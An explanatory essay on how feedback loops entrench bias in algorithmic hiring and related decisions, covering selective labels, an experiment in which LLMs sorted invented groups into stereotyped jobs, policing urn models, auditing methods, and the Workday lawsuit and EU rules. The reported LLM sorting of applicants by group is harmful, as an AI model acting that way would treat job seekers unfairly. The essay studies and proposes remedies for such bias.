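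A statistician might try to fill the gap by giving extra weight to hired people who resemble the rejected ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for this to work. The records must contain everything relevant that influenced the decision, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of being hired. A recruiter who relies on an unrecorded impression from a phone call breaks the first condition. A company that never hires people without a degree breaks the second, because it has no such employees to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete.

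Selective labels don't always harm the group that faced discrimination. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) considers a manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones. Suppose he requires an interview score of at least 5 out of 10 from white applicants and at least 8 from Black applicants, and the records don't include the scores. Among employees with the same résumé, the Black employees will tend to perform better. An algorithm that learns from their performance and can detect race will overestimate Black applicants and select more of them. This reversal depends on a fair measure of performance, and it may disappear if the manager also gives Black employees unfairly low ratings.

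### One early failure

A company can also develop a preference by chance. Suppose people from groups A and B both succeed in a job 80 percent of the time. The company hires one person from each group, and the one from B happens to fail. From then on, it always hires from the group with the better record.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Record after one hire from each group | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
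| Typical record after 100 more hires | 81 of 101 | 0 of 1 |

The company never hires from Group B again, because any record with at least one success is better than a record with none. The chance that one of the first two hires succeeds and the other fails is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. So about a third of companies that followed this rule would exclude one of the groups after two hires.

The opposite mistake, overrating a group, corrects itself because the company hires more people from that group and finds out how they perform. Small groups are at greater risk because one failure matters more in a short record.

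People make this mistake too. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) reports experiments with 2,404 people in which a chance early result could stop participants from trying other groups that were just as good.

### Invented groups in a hiring game

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, gave LLMs a similar task in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. Each model had to fill jobs in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, it saw a vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It chose one, learned at once whether the hire had succeeded, and earned a point if so. Every applicant had a 90 percent chance of success in every job. Their paper lists 16 models, although Yildirim (2026) reports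 15 in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*.

The jobs fell into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how strongly a model sorted the groups into these classes, the researchers used a stratification index:

index = 2 − average over groups of H(p)

H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of a group's distribution across the four classes. It is 2 if the group's jobs are spread evenly and 0 if they are all in one class. The index therefore runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting).

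| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

An index of 1.39 is roughly equivalent to each group having 90 percent of its jobs in one class and the rest spread evenly. For the human participants, the equivalent figure is about 76 percent. Random choice gives an index above zero because 40 hires rarely divide evenly.

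These preferences probably didn't come from the models' training data, because the group that ended up in each kind of job changed from run to run. When Wu and colleagues used real racial groups and stereotyped jobs instead, the two models they tested also sorted the groups strongly into different jobs, but the pattern was much more consistent between runs. Existing stereotypes seem to have mattered more there than the results of earlier hires.

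Newer and larger models sorted people more than older and smaller ones from the same family, even though they did better on the stereotype benchmark BBQ. The researchers attribute this to stronger models drawing more precise conclusions from past results and acting on them. It also fits the rules of the game, because with a 90 percent success rate everywhere, a model loses no points by giving every doctor's job to the Tufa and has no reason to try anyone else. When the success rate was 10 percent, most models sorted less.

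In another version, the groups did differ, with success rates from 75 to 90 percent depending on the job. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. This doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, because 40 hires divided among 16 combinations of group and job class average only 2.5 per combination, too few for anyone to identify the best group reliably. But it does show that strong sorting isn't evidence that a model has found a real difference.

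Rewarding models for trying different groups helped. Each hire earned a bonus of 1 / (1 + n) points, where n is the number of people from that group already hired for that class of job. The first hire therefore earned 1 extra point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted less than random choice would, although Gemini remained biased. Asking the models to be fair worked less well, and raising the setting that makes their answers more random had little effect.

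The bonus rewards almost exactly what the index measures, so its effect partly shows that models follow incentives. It can also reduce the number of successful hires when groups do suit different jobs. Another remedy is to provide more information about individuals. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. An ordinary résumé contains far more information than the game did, so the effect in real hiring may be smaller.

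### Police patrols

Wu and colleagues relate their results to a 2018 model of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. In this model, a police force decides where to patrol by drawing a ball from an urn, which holds balls of one colour for area A and another for area B. It returns the ball and, if the patrol discovers a crime, adds another of the same colour. The model assumes that crime rates stay constant and that patrols discover crime only where they go.

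Let p be the share of balls for area A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a patrol discovers a crime in each area. The expected share of new balls that go to A is

pλ_A / (pλ_A + (1 − p)λ_B)

Suppose patrols discover crime on 6 percent of visits to A and 5 percent of visits to B. If the urn starts evenly split, 55 percent of new balls will at first be for A, which matches the difference in crime. But once A has 70 percent of the balls, it gets 74 percent of the new ones. Eventually almost every patrol goes to A. If the two rates were equal, the urn would have no tendency to move towards either area, so a lead that arose by chance would not be corrected.

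The proposed correction gives less weight to discoveries in areas that police visit often. The force adds a ball with probability 1 − p after discovering a crime in A, and with probability p after discovering one in B. The expected additions are then p(1 − p)λ_A for A and p(1 − p)λ_B for B, so the urn settles at the true ratio of 6 to 5. Crimes reported by residents also help because they don't depend on where patrols go, but in the model they weaken the runaway effect without removing it.

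The correction removes the effect of how often police visit each area, but it can't show whether they behave the same way in both areas. If officers record minor offences more readily in A than in the other area, λ_A will be too high and the corrected urn will reproduce that bias.

### People who learn a system's bias

A biased system can also change the people whose judgements become its future training data. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 people. Fifty of them looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time.

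Fifty other people then judged each set, saw this network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they judged 49.9 percent of sets as sad. While working with it, they initially judged 56.3 percent as sad on average, and 61.4 percent in the last block of trials. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so they had learned its bias and weren't simply accepting its recommendations. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the network's showed no significant change.

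In another experiment, participants saw photographs of six people of different races and genders and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. Afterwards, participants chose white men 38.2 percent of the time, up from 32.4 percent. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share fell slightly, from 28.4 to 27.3 percent.

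The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether any of these changes lasted. In the face experiment, they also didn't train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, which would have completed the loop.

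### Models that learn from other models

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that bias will compound as text and decisions influenced by AI enter the training data of later models. They cite evidence for the separate steps, but no experiment that follows bias through several generations of models trained on each other's text. They also point out that newer models often have larger biases, but newer models also differ in size and training methods, so this doesn't show that model-written text is the cause.

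A simple calculation shows when bias would compound. Let h be the skew in human-written text, s the share of training text that comes from the previous model, and k the skew of a model's output divided by that of its training data. If dₙ is the skew of the training data in generation n, then

dₙ₊₁ = (1 − s)h + s × k × dₙ

Suppose human text has a skew of 10 points and each model exaggerates the skew in its data by half, so k = 1.5. If 20 percent of the training text comes from models (s = 0.2), the skew in the data levels off at 11.4 points. At 50 percent, it levels off at 20 points. Above two thirds, the skew keeps growing until it can't get any larger. If models copy their data exactly (k = 1), the skew stays at 10 points however much text they write. The result depends on both k and s, and k can vary from one kind of bias to another. The calculation also assumes that human text stays the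 same, which would be wrong if people adopted the models' bias.

Models can influence each other without retraining. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had LLMs recommend songs based on their titles and lyrics. In some versions, each LLM could see how often earlier ones had recommended each song. In those versions, the first 30 LLMs' choices usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to LLMs that saw no counts did.

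In this experiment, more capable models were less likely to follow the crowd, whereas in the hiring game they sorted people more. This is possibly because capable models could judge the lyrics for themselves, while in the hiring game they had only group names and past results. The song experiment didn't measure bias between social groups, but a similar process could occur if several screening agents saw each other's scores for an applicant.

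### Breaking the loop

Evidence from real institutions covers only parts of these loops. Courts, lenders and employers have no outcome data for the people they turned away. The policing result comes from a mathematical model, and the experiments with invented groups, faces and songs took place in artificial settings. None of these studies followed an institution through repeated rounds of decisions and retraining.

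The closest evidence comes from the records of a Fortune 500 company. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied which applicants it interviewed for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared its recruiters with two algorithms that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Both algorithms learned from new results as they went along. The ordinary one chose the applicants with the highest predictions. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

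score = predicted chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

For example, an applicant with a predicted chance of 28 percent and a bonus of 8 points would rank above one with 30 percent and a bonus of 2. The bonus is larger for applicants unlike those the company already knows about.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
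| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The bonus led to far more interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants, but also to a hiring rate 5 points lower than the ordinary algorithm's. Even when the algorithms couldn't use race, ethnicity or gender, they selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

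These figures are estimates, because the company never used either algorithm. For applicants the company hadn't interviewed, Li and colleagues inferred the results from similar applicants it had interviewed. They argue that this is reasonable because recruiters saw little beyond the résumé. The company had also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. The main label was still whether the company hired someone, so the algorithms could learn any bias in its interviews.

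Random trials are a simpler way to explore. In the example with groups A and B, the company could reserve one hire in 20 for group B. After 200 more hires, it would have hired ten more people from B, and about eight would have succeeded, raising B's success rate from zero to about 73 percent (8 of 11). An employer can do this fairly cheaply by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the tool would reject. A court can't release dangerous defendants as an experiment, but if it assigns cases at random, it can compare the results of strict and lenient judges.

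Outside data help if they don't depend on the tool's earlier choices. In the calculation about model-written text, adding human text lowers s, which limits the growth of bias. Similarly, an employer could use the results of a skills test that every applicant takes, if the test itself is fair.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes with expert judgements where experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related method in simulations where, as with calls to a child-protection hotline, the outcome is known only for cases that staff choose to investigate. The method did better than the alternatives in every simulation except the one that represented its known weakness. Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice, so an employer that regularly relabels old applications should use new assessors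 who can't see the original decisions or the tool's scores.

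## Auditing the whole decision process and assigning responsibility

A hiring process can put a group at a disadvantage even when each step passes a test for bias. Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply to a company. A tool screens their applications, and a recruiter reads those that pass.

| Step | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passes the application | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 680 of 2,000 (34%) | 0.85 |
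| Recruiter invites the applicant | 400 of 800 (50%) | 289 of 680 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Both steps together | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 289 of 2,000 (14.5%) | 0.72 |

Each step passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.85, but the whole process fails it. When the same group does worse at every step, the ratios multiply, here to about 0.72. In a process with four steps that all have the same ratio, each would need a ratio of about 0.95 for the overall ratio to reach 0.8. A significance test would flag both steps in this example, but with a tenth as many applicants it would flag neither.

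Biases at different steps can also offset each other. If the tool passes too few women and the recruiter then favours women, the overall ratio may look fine even though the tool has rejected capable women before a recruiter could consider them. An auditor therefore needs figures for each step as well as for the whole process.

### How to check a claim that a system is unbiased

An audit starts with a record of who or what decides at each step. For the hiring company, the record covers which applicants skip the tool, which model version and instructions it runs on, where the cut-off is, what the recruiter sees and which results go into the next round of training. Without such a record, it may be impossible to tell even which applicants the tool scored. More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim against Workday, a company that sells hiring software. According to Bot Mutiny's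 *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

The auditor then tests the model with the prompt, job details, document format and cut-off that the company uses. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions to ignore race and gender worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included details about the employer, so a vendor's general test result isn't enough.

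The next step is to compare final decisions made with and without the tool. The company could randomly assign vacancies to be handled with or without it, then compare each group's interview rate. Comparing this year with last year is weaker because the applicants may have changed too. In *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) compare decisions made with and without AI advice to argue that biased advice changes people's choices. If random assignment isn't practical, the company can have the tool score applications but hide the scores from everyone. This shows which applicants the tool would have rejected, but not how recruiters would have reacted to its advice.

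The auditor should break the results down by position and group. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, and pooled figures hid the adverse impact in the pymetrics data.

Finally, the company has to repeat the audit whenever the model, cut-off, prompt or group of recruiters changes. A new model version can reverse the direction of a bias. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, while its later GPT-4o mini favoured Black names. An employer whose vendor had switched from one to the other could have seen the same reversal without changing any of its own settings.

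### Missing data, small groups and secrecy

Many companies don't know which groups their applicants belong to. In the pymetrics data, 52 percent of applicants had no recorded gender and even more had no recorded race. Each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect this information. In the Workday case, the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

An auditor can try to guess group membership from names, but wrong guesses hide real differences. Suppose the true selection rates of two equally large groups are 50 and 39 percent, a ratio of 0.78. If the auditor wrongly assigns a random 20 percent of each group to the other, the measured rates will be 47.8 and 41.2 percent, a ratio of 0.86, and the tool will seem to pass. Paired tests avoid this problem because the tester chooses what signals group membership.

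Small groups are also hard to test. With a minimum of 30 applicants per group, Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer than half of the positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. Even 30 applicants can be too few to establish a disparity. If a tool passes 580 of 1,000 white applicants, the result for a group of 30 is statistically significant only if 12 or fewer pass, a pass-rate ratio of 0.69 or lower. If 13 pass, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule but could be due to chance. Combining several hiring rounds for the same position helps, provided the tool hasn't changed in between.

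The information needed for an audit is also often divided between the vendor, which has the model, and the employer, which has the applicants' records. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers and Workday isn't free to access them. HR Dive reported that the judge did order Workday to list the customers that had switched on its AI features. Researchers without a court order depend on the vendor's voluntary cooperation. Even pymetrics required Bommasani's team to keep proprietary information confidential and gave them access only until the end of 2025.

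### US law after the 2025 executive order

Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of their group. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that disproportionately harms a group and that the employer can't justify. Most claims about biased software allege disparate impact, because it doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. Title VII also forbids employers to set different pass marks by race or sex on employment tests, so an employer can't correct a disparity by lowering the pass mark for one group.

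On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Wilson and Caliskan report that the EEOC then halted its investigations of disparate impact claims. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the federal government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that disparate impact enforcement contradicts Title VII.

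An executive order can't repeal a law, however, and applicants can still sue. The order mainly shifts the work of proving a case from federal investigators to private plaintiffs, who have more trouble getting data.

State laws differ on whether intent matters. Wilson and Caliskan note that a 2025 Texas law makes developers and users of AI liable only if they meant to discriminate. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

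### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, and that the plaintiffs argue the mention of Morehouse College on Mobley's résumé could have signalled his race.

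The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that in July 2024 she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a nationwide age claim. In June 2026 she ruled that under California law an agent such as Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this liability could extend to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from California.

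The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this in November and asked the judge to split the age group into individual cases. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

One of Workday's arguments resembles a comparison with and without the tool. The company says plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, and the plaintiffs' long lists of rejections are weak evidence of bias, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. Both sides need the results of applicants who didn't join.

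### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools for hiring decisions must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The law requires impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity but not by age or disability, both of which are at issue in the Workday case. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day. Mills reports that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found fault with the law's enforcement.

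Even with good enforcement, an annual audit can miss a model update made a month later, and one overall ratio for a tool can hide adverse impact in particular positions. An audit can also comply with the law without measuring what recruiters do with the tool's output, because the law covers the tool itself.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk, and the duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

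The postponed duties cover several stages where bias can enter. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must examine their data for bias and take steps to detect, prevent and correct it. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Experiments in which reviewers followed biased recommendations suggest that appointing such people won't be enough unless someone also measures their decisions.

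A hiring tool already on the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. A city could therefore run a welfare model like Amsterdam's for years before the duties applied.

The Act had let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a already helps auditors by extending this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only if other data won't do, and they must protect the data and delete them afterwards. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as happens when a company retrains a tool on its own decisions. But it doesn't require deployers to look for bias, and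 it forbids passing the data to other parties, which could make it hard for an employer and a vendor to audit a tool together.

### Who should answer for bias that depends on context?

Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko argues in the law school's *Bias in Large Language Models* that rules should place responsibility mainly on the companies that use a model, which could audit it in their own setting. His team's pruning experiments removed less bias when the researchers chose which neurons to delete in one context and tested the model in another. He concludes that a developer can't supply a single correction for every use, but accepts that there are good reasons to hold developers accountable for some harms.

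Workday makes a similar argument about its own products. It says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each customer switches features on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject.

The case for holding developers responsible is that they control things their customers can't change. An employer usually can't inspect the training data or edit the weights, and a small one may never have enough applicants to detect a bias. A vendor that serves hundreds of employers can find a fault once and fix it for all of them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on a related point in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The judge wrote that whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants is a common question, however much weight each employer gives to the system's recommendations. She had earlier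 found it plausible that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying employers' criteria mechanically.

Nyarko's argument is stronger for the developer of a general chatbot, who can't foresee every use, than for a hiring vendor, who chose the context and can test for it. Even for general models, the evidence is limited, because the pruning experiments used one small model and Karvonen and Marks's edit to models' activations worked in many hiring settings. The case for making developers responsible will become stronger if they find corrections that work across many more uses.

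So far, the court has based its distinction on who controls the screening. Strydom explains that Workday can be liable as an agent for what its own AI does, but not for screening on criteria that an employer chose. This works well when the fault lies in one step, but in the example of the 4,000 applicants, the vendor and the recruiter could each point to a ratio of 0.85. Only the employer can see the combined result, so it is the obvious party to answer for the whole process. To find the cause, it also needs the vendor's scores and a history of model changes. It can demand both in the contract before it buys the tool.
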